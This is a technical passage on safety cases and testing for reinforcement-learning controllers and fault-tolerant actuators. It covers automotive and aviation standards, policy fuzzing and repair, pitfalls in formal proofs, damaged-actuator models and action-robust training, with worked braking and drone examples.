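UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, addresses the quality of the safety case. Beuse and Lieu describe its March 2022 second edition as the first standard to cover all of safety assurance for automated vehicles, and say it stresses repeatable assessment of how thorough the safety case is. The standard therefore covers both policy and implementation errors, but the developer chooses the claims and the evidence. It does not cover road tests of prototypes under human supervision, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those.

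ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is narrower and applies to AI components in road vehicles. It supplements the two older ISO standards without replacing either. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers derive safety requirements for the trained component, link each one to requirements on the training data, test the component alone and inside the vehicle, and monitor it in use. Most of this evidence concerns policy errors, including those that begin with a wrong estimate of the surroundings. ISO 26262 still covers faults such as a seized brake. The specification also requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation. A company that releases periodic updates can meet this requirement, but it is hard to see how Bragg and Habli's continuously learning controller could.

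European aviation has moved more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI. In the guidance, the agency asks for "learning assurance", or evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model, because engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour line by line from requirements to code. Learning assurance provides part of the evidence a safety case needs about policy errors. For equipment failures, applicants still rely on aviation's established safety assessment, which sets very low target rates for catastrophic failures.

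### Hazards between the branches

When separate teams argue separate branches, both can finish their work and still leave a hazard that neither covers. The simplest cause is a mismatch of numbers. Suppose the team responsible for normal operation assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s², but the fault team's detector raises an alarm only below 4 m/s². Worn brakes that deliver 4.2 m/s² set off no alarm. From 20 m/s the car now needs 47.6 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 45 m away at 4.7 m/s. Testing missed this hazard because the teams tested the driving policy with good brakes and the detector with bad ones.

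Either team could close this gap. The controller could plan for the weakest brakes that the detector lets through, which would limit the car to 19 m/s when it can see 45 m of clear road, or the detector could raise its alarm at 4.5 m/s². But someone first has to notice that the braking the controller assumes and the detector's alarm threshold depend on each other.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe a gap that comes from the ratings themselves. Their worked example is a perception component in a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The driver remains responsible for supervising. The component determines whether the road is suitable, and it may mistake an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway. The car then offers hands-off driving where it cannot steer reliably, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and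 hits another vehicle.

Under ISO 26262, unintended activation of the feature received ratings of S2, E2 and C2. The total is 6, one short of ASIL A, so the component was labelled QM, on the reasoning that the driver is responsible for checking the road. That reasoning relies on the driver's attention just after the feature has indicated that the driver can let go of the wheel. Under ISO 21448, the hazard received the same severity and controllability ratings, but that standard calls for further assessment whenever both are above zero, however rarely the situation arises. The hazard therefore needed no safety measures under ISO 26262 but a full assessment of the remaining risk under ISO 21448. A company that used the QM label to decide which components to examine would have skipped this one.

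They propose examining every AI perception component under ISO 21448, whatever its ASIL, and applying ISO/PAS 8800 if a hazard is found. To show how this might work, they derive requirements for the road-recognition component. It must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar data, and classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence that the car is on a suitable road falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin slowing within 100 milliseconds.

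The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The component updates its confidence at least five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 180 errors an hour, so the limit of one error in ten hours is 1,800 times as strict. At 100 km/h, that limit is equivalent to one error per 1,000 km. The same paper's illustrative target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so other safeguards would still have to prevent all but one in a thousand errors from leading to harm.

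The figures are a proof of concept, but the calculation shows that somebody has to connect a component's accuracy with the risk to the whole car. Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring each requirement in tests, estimating the resulting risk and tightening the requirement until the risk is low enough, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Their case is limited as evidence because they assumed that the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it, and they report no crash that followed from a QM label. It does show that a team can apply ISO 26262 correctly and still leave a dangerous component unexamined.

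Beuse and Lieu consider connecting overlapping standards one of the main purposes of a safety case. Under Trustworthy, Aurora claims that it reviews the prevailing standards and documents how it follows them. It expects matching evidence under Proficient, where engineers trace those standards to particular requirements. Each claim has a single owner, who must ensure that its evidence is complete. Beuse and Lieu admit that ownership becomes difficult when a claim needs people from several departments, as a claim about the mismatched brake figures would.

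Another approach is to start from the hazard and consider the standards later. STPA works this way, so worn brakes and an over-optimistic braking rule appear in the same analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend STPA because it covers functional safety and SOTIF together. The analyst can then assign each cause to whichever standard has the right tools for it. The evidence still has to be produced, which is harder for the braking rule than for the worn brakes.

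## Showing that a policy chooses safe actions

Engineers can measure worn brakes on a test rig, but to show that a learned policy brakes in time, they need a chain of evidence from a safety requirement to the release of the trained policy.

### Six stages from requirement to release

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a chain, called AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for components that learn from labelled examples, such as a program that recognises pedestrians in pictures.

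| Stage | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against |
| Data management | Requirements for the training data and their justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| Model learning | The trained policy, a log of design choices such as the reward, and internal test results |
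| Model verification | Results from the verification plan, with a log |
| Model deployment | Test results for the complete system, and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage also contributes a piece of the safety argument. If the policy fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage.

Data management is the part that differs most from the original method. A pedestrian detector learns from a fixed set of pictures that engineers can inspect, whereas a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. The developers therefore write plans instead of collecting datasets, and must show that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they cannot tune the policy to the tests.

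Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, in an area with one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. They require the vehicle to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
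|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from a simplified model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The policy appeared to meet every requirement until the verification team started it 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle, where it failed to meet the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data management stage, so the demonstration never reaches deployment.

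Even the earlier passes were weak evidence that the policy met its requirements. With 1,000 trials, the sampling error on the success rate is about 3 percentage points either way, so a measured 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test result is an average. Many missions could have spent well over 20 steps in those zones even though the average was 15.94, and the team would have had to count those missions to check the requirement.

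A list of questions can expose gaps of this kind earlier. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) wrote 17 questions because they were concerned that the claims in a safety case can reinforce its writers' bias. One question asks whether the system can detect situations outside its training. A specialist in learned drone control had no complete answer and assumed that the drone already had some way of detecting anomalies. A developer who started with the claim "the system detects unfamiliar situations" might not have examined that assumption.

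### Testing a drone one phase at a time

The tests that started near the obstacle were useful, but somebody had to think of them. RL-STPA, which adapts STPA to learned policies, gives analysts a more systematic way to choose such tests.

Senczyszyn and colleagues studied a delivery drone whose flight has three phases: takeoff and travel, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the policy on the whole flight so it can learn behaviour that spans several phases, but evaluate each phase separately. Besides wind, they plan to test disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed readings, fog and a partly blocked field of view.

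The study concerns navigation and landing, but its published results cover only obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach the same distance on the other side. It flew 20 times at each wind speed and succeeded as follows.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The rate was 90% with three trees close together and no wind. The researchers concluded from the flight paths that the drone's avoidance manoeuvres were too weak among the three trees, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the 9 m/s wind.

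An analyst can use such findings to limit where the drone may fly or to change its training, and Senczyszyn and colleagues do both. They judge the drone safe to deploy around obstacles like those in training and in winds up to 4.5 m/s. They also add training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves out the results of the retraining, but according to the team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

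That improvement shows that most of the original failures were policy errors, although hitting a tree in a strong wind might seem like an implementation error because wind is an outside disturbance. The retrained policy succeeded far more often with the same drone, so better commands had been available.

There is little evidence for the 4.5 m/s limit. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14%, and 19 successes with a rate of about 22%. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the drone stays at least 25 cm from obstacles, which is one of the study's own safety constraints. The paper reports that the drone broke this constraint even with one tree and no wind, but the slides list it as met in that condition. A wind speed limit should be based on how often the drone keeps this distance as well as how often it reaches the other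 side.

### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

A hazard analysis can also expose a danger that the reward omits. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a policy that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, the policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

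From clinical knowledge, the researchers identified one hazard, a sudden major change in the vasopressor dose, and set the threshold at 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between consecutive steps. A rapid fall in the dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a rapid rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. They then compared the learned policy's recommendations with clinicians' treatments in a database of real cases. The policy recommended a sudden major change for 35% of patients, while clinicians made one for 2.6%.

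McDermid and Jia traced the problem to two omissions. The patient data given to the policy did not include how much the dose had changed since the previous step, so training could not reliably teach it to avoid jumps. The cost function, which training tries to minimise, also contained no penalty for large changes. After the researchers added both, the share of patients with a sudden major change in dose fell by 77.5%, to 7.87%.

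The revised policy still exposes three times as many patients to the hazard as the clinicians did. It is unclear whether that is good enough, because the requirement was only to bring the rate "closer to" the clinicians' and gave no figure. Zero may not be the right target either, since emergencies may have justified some of the clinicians' sudden dose changes. The result also covers only one hazard. A policy that changes doses gradually can still recommend the wrong dose, and the comparison does not show whether more patients would have recovered.

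### Searching for the decision at fault

In the sepsis study, experts named the hazard and then looked for it. Jain and colleagues automate more of this work. An engineer specifies which outcomes count as harm, and the program searches for runs of the policy that end in harm, checks that the harm was avoidable and finds the decision that caused it. The earlier example of a car approaching a stopped van shows the three steps. The policy under test carries on when the car is 45 m and 35 m from the van and brakes at 25 m, too late to stop if the van stays where it is.

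The program starts with a search that software testers call fuzzing. It picks a random starting state and runs the policy. When a command can have several outcomes, the program favours the one that looks closest to harm, judged by a rough measure such as the distance between the car and the van. If several outcomes are equally close, it looks further ahead. Here it chooses the outcome in which the van does not move, and the run ends in a crash.

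Next, the program checks, for each state in that run, whether any policy could have avoided harm with certainty. The algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries each available action, follows all its possible outcomes and backtracks when one of them leads to harm. It marks a state as safe once it finds choices that always reach the goal or keep the system in a harmless loop. It finds that braking from 45 m avoids the crash, so the policy is at fault. If it found no safe choice in any state of the run, the crash would have been unavoidable.

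To locate the fault, the program works backwards from the crash until it reaches a safe state, here the one at 35 m. The decision to continue from that state is the one to repair. The program stores the result of each check so it does not repeat the work for earlier states.

Jain and colleagues tried this on neural-network policies for 13 kinds of problem, including moving trucks, stacking blocks and balancing a pole. When commands could have several outcomes, the biased search usually found many more unsafe runs than a search that chose outcomes at random. Most checks for avoidable harm took a fraction of a second, and the program found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs. The search found no unsafe runs in the block-stacking problems, but this does not prove that those policies were safe.

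The speed of the checks depends on the problem. Schmalz and Jain constructed a problem in which TarjanSafe must follow every path through a series of layers, and each extra layer doubles the number of paths. With 50 layers, the problem has 102 states but about 10¹⁵ paths. Their algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it meets an unsafe state. iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the original problems, and its running time cannot grow exponentially in this way.

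### When nobody can list the outcomes

TarjanSafe needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action. A realistic driving simulator doesn't provide this list, so testers need another way to tell whether a crash was avoidable. The requirement to establish avoidability goes back to the framework in *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz and colleagues.

One solution is to run a second policy in the same scenario. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) counted a crash only when an independently trained policy completed the scenario. This check can miss real errors, because the researchers discard any case in which both policies crash, even though a third policy might have succeeded. Their second driving policy itself failed in 2.5% of random scenarios. One successful run is also weaker evidence than TarjanSafe provides, because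 it does not show that the second policy would succeed under every possible outcome.

Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare the final policy with versions of it saved during training. If a saved version does better from some state, the final policy has a bug there. They also switch between versions during a run, which can reveal a better course of action that no single version would have followed.

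Kang and colleagues used their check to compare five fuzzing methods with purely random testing. Each method had five 12-hour attempts at each of three problems, one of which was driving in the CARLA simulator. A "crash" in the driving problem could be a collision or a failure to reach the destination in time. MDPFuzz found the most distinct crashes, averaging 291, compared with 157 for random testing and 77 for the least productive method. The totals varied greatly between attempts, and the standard deviation for MDPFuzz was more than half its average.

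These totals are a poor guide to the number of errors in the policy. The researchers counted two crashes as distinct if they began from slightly different positions, so one error could account for hundreds of crashes. When they grouped the driving crashes by how the car behaved, the crashes MDPFuzz found fell into two groups on average, compared with about six for random testing and about ten for a method that generates scenarios with a diffusion model. Different methods also found crashes from largely different starting conditions. A developer who stops testing when one method finds nothing new may therefore leave many of the policy's errors undiscovered.

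### Repairing the policy

After testers find a bad decision, the developer has to correct it without making good ones worse. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, does this for policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of checks to the current state and gives every action a score. The policy adds up each action's scores across the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

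To repair a fault, their program changes the stored scores as little as possible so that the policy no longer chooses the faulty action in that state. If no set of scores can fix all the faults, the program adds a tree that distinguishes between the conflicting states. It then searches for new faults and repairs them. When it finds no more, it tries to prove that the policy is safe. The table shows some of the results, measured over up to 10,000 starting states.

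| Problem | Starts from which the policy is unsafe | Runs that reach the goal | Attempted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-parts logistics, five jigs (frames that carry the parts) | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | Succeeded |
| Following a car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | Ran out of memory |
| Truck on a one-way road, larger version | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | Ran out of time |
| Truck on an icy two-way road, smaller version | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | Succeeded |
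| Stacking eight blocks, one version | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | Ran out of time |

Six of the 21 problems in the main results ended with a proof of safety. Repair usually left the policy at least as good at reaching its goal, because a run that ends in harm never reaches it. The main exception was block stacking, where repair removed a few unsafe decisions but introduced many poor ones. The repaired policy often cycled through the same states, which is harmless but leaves the blocks unstacked.

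The repairs also corrected faulty decisions that the search had not found, because similar states share scores and correcting the decision in one often corrects it in others. When Cascioli and colleagues instead blocked the faulty action only in the exact states where they had found faults, the policy for the icy two-way road remained unsafe from 99.2% of starts. Changing the scores reduced that figure to zero.

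The method assumes that a safe policy exists. On an icy one-way road, where the truck might slide past its packages whatever it did, the policy was unsafe from every starting point before and after the repair. The method also relies on the structure of decision trees, in which each state uses only one set of scores per tree. In a neural network, any weight may affect the decision in any state, so correcting one decision without changing others is harder.

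Developers can instead retrain a network on the crashes that testing has found. Kang and colleagues report that retraining on crashes from most fuzzing methods made policies more robust, and that methods designed to find varied crashes brought the largest gains. They kept 1,000 random scenarios out of the retraining to check for new failures it might introduce, which tests on the old crashes alone would miss.

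### What a proof adds

On the icy two-way road, Cascioli and colleagues first used search and repair alone, which left the policy unsafe from 29.3% of starts. The verification program then found unsafe runs that the search had missed, and after further repairs it proved the policy safe. Such a proof covers every run that the model allows, including those that nobody tested. Proofs can take a lot of computing time, however, and many of the attempts exceeded their 12-hour limit.

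A proof can still mislead if the model leaves out the runs that matter. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, a proof that a car with a faulty controller never hits an obstacle. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about machines that move continuously while a computer makes decisions at intervals.

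The modeled car has an ordinary controller that requests an acceleration and a safety controller that either accepts the request or brakes. The model runs in rounds of up to one second. In each round, it places an obstacle, the two controllers act, and the car moves. No controller can stop a fast car for an obstacle that appears right in front of it, so the model assumes that the obstacle is always at least one braking distance away. The model makes this assumption again in every round, so it may be less reasonable than it seems.

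The fault is in the safety controller's rule. It accepts an acceleration if the car cannot pass the obstacle within the next second, without checking whether the car could still stop afterwards. Suppose the car is at rest, 1 m from the obstacle, and can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². It can cover at most 1 m in the next second, so the safety controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs

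1.8² / (2 × 3) = 0.54 m

to stop, but only 0.1 m remains. To stop in that distance it would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do.

On a real road, the car would hit a stationary obstacle. In the model, a new round begins and the assumption again requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 m away. The model therefore excludes the case where the obstacle stays still and keeps only those where it has moved at least 0.44 m farther away. No collision occurs in the remaining cases, so the proof succeeds.

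### Two checks on the assumptions

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this error by strengthening the proof's invariant, a statement that must be true at the start and remain true after every round. The misleading proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which holds until the moment of impact. They instead require an invariant that always allows the obstacle to stay where it is. In this example, "the car can still stop before the obstacle" is strong enough. The faulty controller violates it after one second, so the proof correctly fails.

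Their corrected controller accepts an acceleration only if the car could still stop after a full second at the maximum. From rest, that requires

1 + 2² / (2 × 3) = 1.67 m

of clear road. With the obstacle 1 m away, the controller refuses the request.

An assumption can also be so restrictive that the safety controller has nothing to do. In a second version of the model, the researchers assume that the ordinary controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one round than its current braking distance. The proof again succeeds with the same faulty safety controller. The car starts at rest, so its braking distance is zero and the ordinary controller can never set it in motion. An engineer can detect this problem by deleting the safety controller from the model and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof provided no evidence about the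 safety controller.

Engineers also have to check the formula they want to prove. In the published AMLAS-RL example, the formula for reaching the goal contains the code for a collision, so as printed it requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results have the right labels, but a team that entered the formula as printed would have checked the wrong requirement. Someone who did not write the formula should compare it with the original requirement, as stated in words.

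### The assumption that commands take effect

Most of this evidence is based on the assumption that the machine carries out the policy's commands. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle's dynamics perfectly. Kang and colleagues vary the route, weather and traffic in their driving tests but do not include brake or steering faults. The sepsis study counts the doses the policy recommends but does not examine whether patients would receive them.

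Some studies partly account for actions that are not carried out correctly. In some of Jain and colleagues' truck problems, an attempt to slow down may fail, so the policy has to allow for that. Senczyszyn and colleagues include slow and noisy actuators in their list of disturbances, but their published results cover only wind and obstacles. Developers can also train a policy to handle failed actions, but they then have to decide which failures to include.

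The corrected braking proof shows how much can depend on this assumption. Its model assumes that the car's acceleration always equals the commanded value and that the brakes can deliver at least 3 m/s². Suppose the obstacle is 1.67 m away, just far enough for the controller to allow one second of full acceleration. After that second, the car is travelling at 2 m/s with 0.67 m left, just enough to stop at 3 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 1.8 m/s², the car needs 1.11 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s, even though the controller followed its proven rule throughout.

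## Keeping a system safe when commands do not take effect

A braking rule that engineers have proved correct can still fail if the brakes are worn. To guard against this, engineers need to describe how a damaged actuator behaves. They can then design the machine to detect the damage and work around it, or train the policy to operate when some commands fail.

### A model of a damaged actuator

Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on cars that keep driving with faulty brakes, motors, steering or tyres. Many of them use the same model. If the controller commands an input *u*, the damaged actuator applies

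*u*′ = ε*u* + *b*.

Here ε is the effectiveness factor, between 0 and 1, and *b* is an offset that the controller cannot change. A healthy actuator has ε = 1 and *b* = 0. Each common fault corresponds to particular values of ε and *b*.

| Fault | ε | *b* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial loss | Between 0 and 1 | 0 | A leak leaves a brake with 60% of its force |
| Jamming | 0 | A constant | A rudder sticks at 5 degrees |
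| Floating | 0 | 0, where *u* is a force or torque | A steering motor loses power and the road turns the wheels |
| Running to the limit | 0 | The largest or smallest possible value | A faulty valve applies a brake fully |

A late response needs a third number, the delay τ. The actuator then applies ε*u*(*t* − τ) + *b* at time *t*. For the car that commands full braking at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, delay and weakness use up the same margin. The car stops in time if

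20τ + 33.3/ε ≤ 45.

Brakes at 90% effectiveness need 37 m to stop the car, which leaves room for a delay of 0.4 seconds.

Other researchers in Stolte's survey describe damage as a smaller range of possible inputs. A brake with ε = 0.6 and a brake that cannot exceed 3.6 m/s² are equally weak in an emergency. In daily driving, the first brakes less than commanded at every stop, while the second carries out gentle commands exactly, so its fault goes unnoticed until the car needs full braking.

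Partial loss of an actuator's effectiveness can also make a machine unstable. In *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010) simulate a system whose deviations grow by themselves at a rate equal to their size. The controller pushes back with 1.5 times the deviation, plus a term for the deviation accumulated so far. If a damaged actuator keeps only a fraction ε of its effectiveness, the direct push falls to 1.5ε times the deviation. To overcome the growth, 1.5ε must exceed 1, so the system is stable only if ε is above two thirds. When they cut the effectiveness to 50%, the output swung more and more widely.

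### Preparing for the fault

Engineers start with failure analysis, listing the ways each actuator can fail and working out what each failure does to the whole machine. Stolte's survey sorts the damage into nine types, including a wheel that locks, steering that turns too slowly and a burst tyre. Engineers will find much more published work on some types than on others. Sixty-six of the surveyed publications deal with a motor or brake that delivers no torque, but only six deal with a wheel that locks or spins.

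A second actuator is the obvious protection, but Stolte points out that it adds cost, weight and bulk, and Verhaegen and colleagues consider duplicate actuators often impractical for these reasons. Sensors are smaller, so designers can more easily fit three and compare their readings. A second actuator also does not help if the same cause disables both, or if the first jams and holds the part in place so that the second cannot move it.

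Designers can instead rely on different kinds of actuators that affect the same motion. For example, a car can turn by steering or by braking one side harder than the other. Verhaegen and colleagues recount how the crew of United Airlines flight 232 steered with the throttles of the two wing engines after a hydraulic failure disabled all the control surfaces at 37,000 feet. The plane crash-landed at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

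Engineers test whether a substitute works by causing the fault on purpose, which is called fault injection. They can scale down a motor's torque in a simulator or switch off a motor on a real robot. The timing of the fault matters as much as its type, because a robot may cope easily with losing a leg motor while standing but fall if it loses the same motor in mid-stride. The injected faults should also cover every type in the table above. A test that only multiplies commands by ε, with no offset, leaves out jamming and running to the limit.

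### Detecting the loss

A detector usually predicts how the machine should respond to each command and compares the prediction with the measured response. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) simulates an aircraft whose rudder sticks 1.5 seconds into the flight. The difference between the predicted and measured accelerations grows until it passes a threshold. The program then updates its model of what each control surface does and uses the healthy surfaces more, and the aircraft returns to its commanded motion after a short disturbance.

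Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from gusts and sensor noise, but after a fault the aircraft then flies for longer with a controller designed for a working rudder. Some faults also need a more elaborate detector. *LPV model-based robust diagnosis of flight actuator faults* (Varga and Ossmann) presents one for actuators that jam, run away, oscillate or lose efficiency.

Verhaegen and colleagues warn that specialists often design the fault detector and the fault-tolerant controller separately. Detector designers often ignore the effect of the controller's feedback, and controller designers often assume a perfect detector. When engineers combine two such designs, a late or imprecise diagnosis can make the machine unstable.

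### Reallocating the work: an example

Suppose a 1,600 kg car has a separate brake on each wheel, and each brake can supply up to 2,400 N. Together they supply up to 9,600 N, which gives the usual deceleration of 6 m/s². The front left brake then fails completely.

Full braking on the other three wheels supplies 7,200 N, or 4.5 m/s². But the right side now pulls back with 4,800 N and the left side with only 2,400 N. If the wheels are 0.8 m from the centre line, the difference produces a turning moment of

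(4,800 − 2,400) × 0.8 = 1,920 N·m,

which swings the car to the right. The controller can remove the moment by braking less on the right, or it can cancel it by steering. If the axles are 2.8 m apart, sideways tyre forces of 1,920 / 2.8 ≈ 690 N, in opposite directions at the front and rear, are enough.

| Response | Left side | Right side | Deceleration | From 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
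| All four brakes work | 4,800 N | 4,800 N | 6 m/s² | Stops in 33.3 m |
| Brake less on the right | 2,400 N | 2,400 N | 3 m/s² | Hits it at 11.4 m/s |
| Brake fully on three wheels and steer | 2,400 N | 4,800 N | 4.5 m/s² | Stops in 44.4 m |

Steering therefore saves the car with 0.6 m to spare. The calculation leaves out the shift of weight to the front wheels and assumes that the tyres have enough grip to brake and steer at once. On a slippery road they may not, and the controller would have to brake less hard to keep the car straight.

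A larger machine needs a program to find commands that stay within each actuator's range and together produce the required forces and moments. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) assigns an effectiveness factor to each of the 11 actuators on a drone with both rotors and control surfaces. Multiplying each actuator's contribution by its factor gives the forces and moments the damaged drone can still produce.

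### When no command can help

Control authority is the range of effects that the working actuators can still produce. If the machine needs an effect outside that range, no policy can produce it. If the obstacle were 40 m away instead of 45 m, the damaged car would need to decelerate at 5 m/s² to stop in time. It can decelerate at no more than 4.5 m/s², so it would have to steer around the obstacle to avoid a collision.

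A robot arm with a single motor at each joint has no backup when one fails. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) states that the total loss of such an actuator cannot be compensated for, and recommends repairing it, replacing it or adding another. The arm may still be able to do tasks that do not need that joint.

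A machine can sometimes keep its most important functions by giving up another. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has no spare rotor, but according to *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (2021), it can cope with losing one by giving up control of its heading and landing on the other three. It has to change strategy quickly, so it needs to detect the failure fast.

Landing is the drone's minimal risk condition, the stable state that a system moves to when it cannot safely continue. The system must be able to reach that state with its remaining control authority. A car heading for the shoulder with a failed front brake should slow down before it changes lanes, because it can no longer stop hard if it needs to. If it assumes braking of only 3 m/s², in case the road is too slippery for the steering correction, it must travel no faster than 16.4 m/s to stop within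 45 m of clear road. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs enough authority to fly level, turn and descend until it reaches a runway.

Stolte adds that the layers above the motion controller, which choose the route and the manoeuvre, also have to adapt. If these layers still plan for full braking, the car drives too fast. This is the policy error described earlier for brakes known to be weak. Any safety monitor needs the same reduced limits.

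### Training for failed actions

Verhaegen and colleagues call a design active if it detects a fault and then changes the controller. A passive design uses one fixed controller that tolerates a chosen set of faults without detecting them. Reinforcement learning can produce a passive design by training the policy against a simulated opponent that interferes with its actions.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two kinds of interference. Let *a* be the action the policy chooses, *ā* the action an adversary chooses, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's strength.

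- In the replacement model, the machine carries out *a* with probability 1 − α and *ā* with probability α.
- In the blending model, the machine always carries out the mixture (1 − α)*a* + α*ā*.

In both models, the best policy earns the highest expected reward against the most harmful adversary. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot. Blending also matches the model of a damaged actuator, with ε = 1 − α and *b* = α*ā*. At α = 0.1, training prepares the policy for an actuator that has lost 10% of its effectiveness and has the worst offset the adversary can add.

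Replacement is a special case of an older method, robust planning, in which designers list the dynamics they consider plausible and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Suppose the robot is in state *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes it to state *s*′. With the adversary at work, the probability becomes

(1 − α)*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + α*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *ā*).

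The outcome for the robot is the same as if its actions were left unchanged and the world responded to them in this altered way. Each rule the adversary might follow produces one altered world, whose rewards change in the same proportions. Planning against the worst adversary therefore means planning for the worst of these worlds. The designers only have to choose α, but they can represent only the worlds that such an adversary could create.

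Under replacement, at least one optimal policy always chooses the same action in a given state, but under blending the optimal policy may have to choose partly at random, because an adversary who can predict the action can counter it more effectively.

A model in which an adversary replaces each action with probability α fits lost messages better than broken parts. Replacements at successive steps are independent, so at α = 0.1 the chance that ten actions in a row are all replaced is 1 in 10 billion. A jammed joint, by contrast, corrupts every action until somebody repairs it.

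### A path along a cliff

A small example shows how replacement changes a decision. A robot can reach its goal in four steps along the edge of a cliff or in six steps along an inland path behind a wall. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. If every action works, the edge path is better by 2 points.

Now let α = 0.1. On the edge path, the adversary uses any action it replaces to send the robot over the cliff. The chance of at least one replacement in four steps is

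1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%.

Inland, a replaced action can at worst send the robot back one step. The robot advances 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 steps per move on average, so it needs about 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 moves.

| | Edge path | Inland path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if every action works | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of a fall at α = 0.1 | 34.4% | 0 |
| Expected cost at α = 0.1 | 37.8 | 7.5 |

The inland path becomes the better choice once α exceeds about 0.5%. The adversary is a pessimistic assumption, since a real fault would not always send the agent toward the cliff. If the replacement action moved the agent in one of four directions at random, the risk on the edge path would be roughly 10%, but the inland path would still be better.

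### Results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested both models on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained two neural networks together, one to control the robot and one to act as the adversary, and compared the resulting controller with one trained by the same method without an adversary. They chose their settings, including α = 0.1, on a one-legged hopping robot and applied them to other robots. In the tests, they changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones.

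On most of the robots, both models produced policies that coped better with these changes. The policies also scored higher without interference. The researchers suggest that the adversary keeps the network from relying too closely on the details of its training. It also makes the robot try a wider range of actions. With replacement, the hopping robot's policy did better than the comparison policy even without the random noise that usually encourages exploration.

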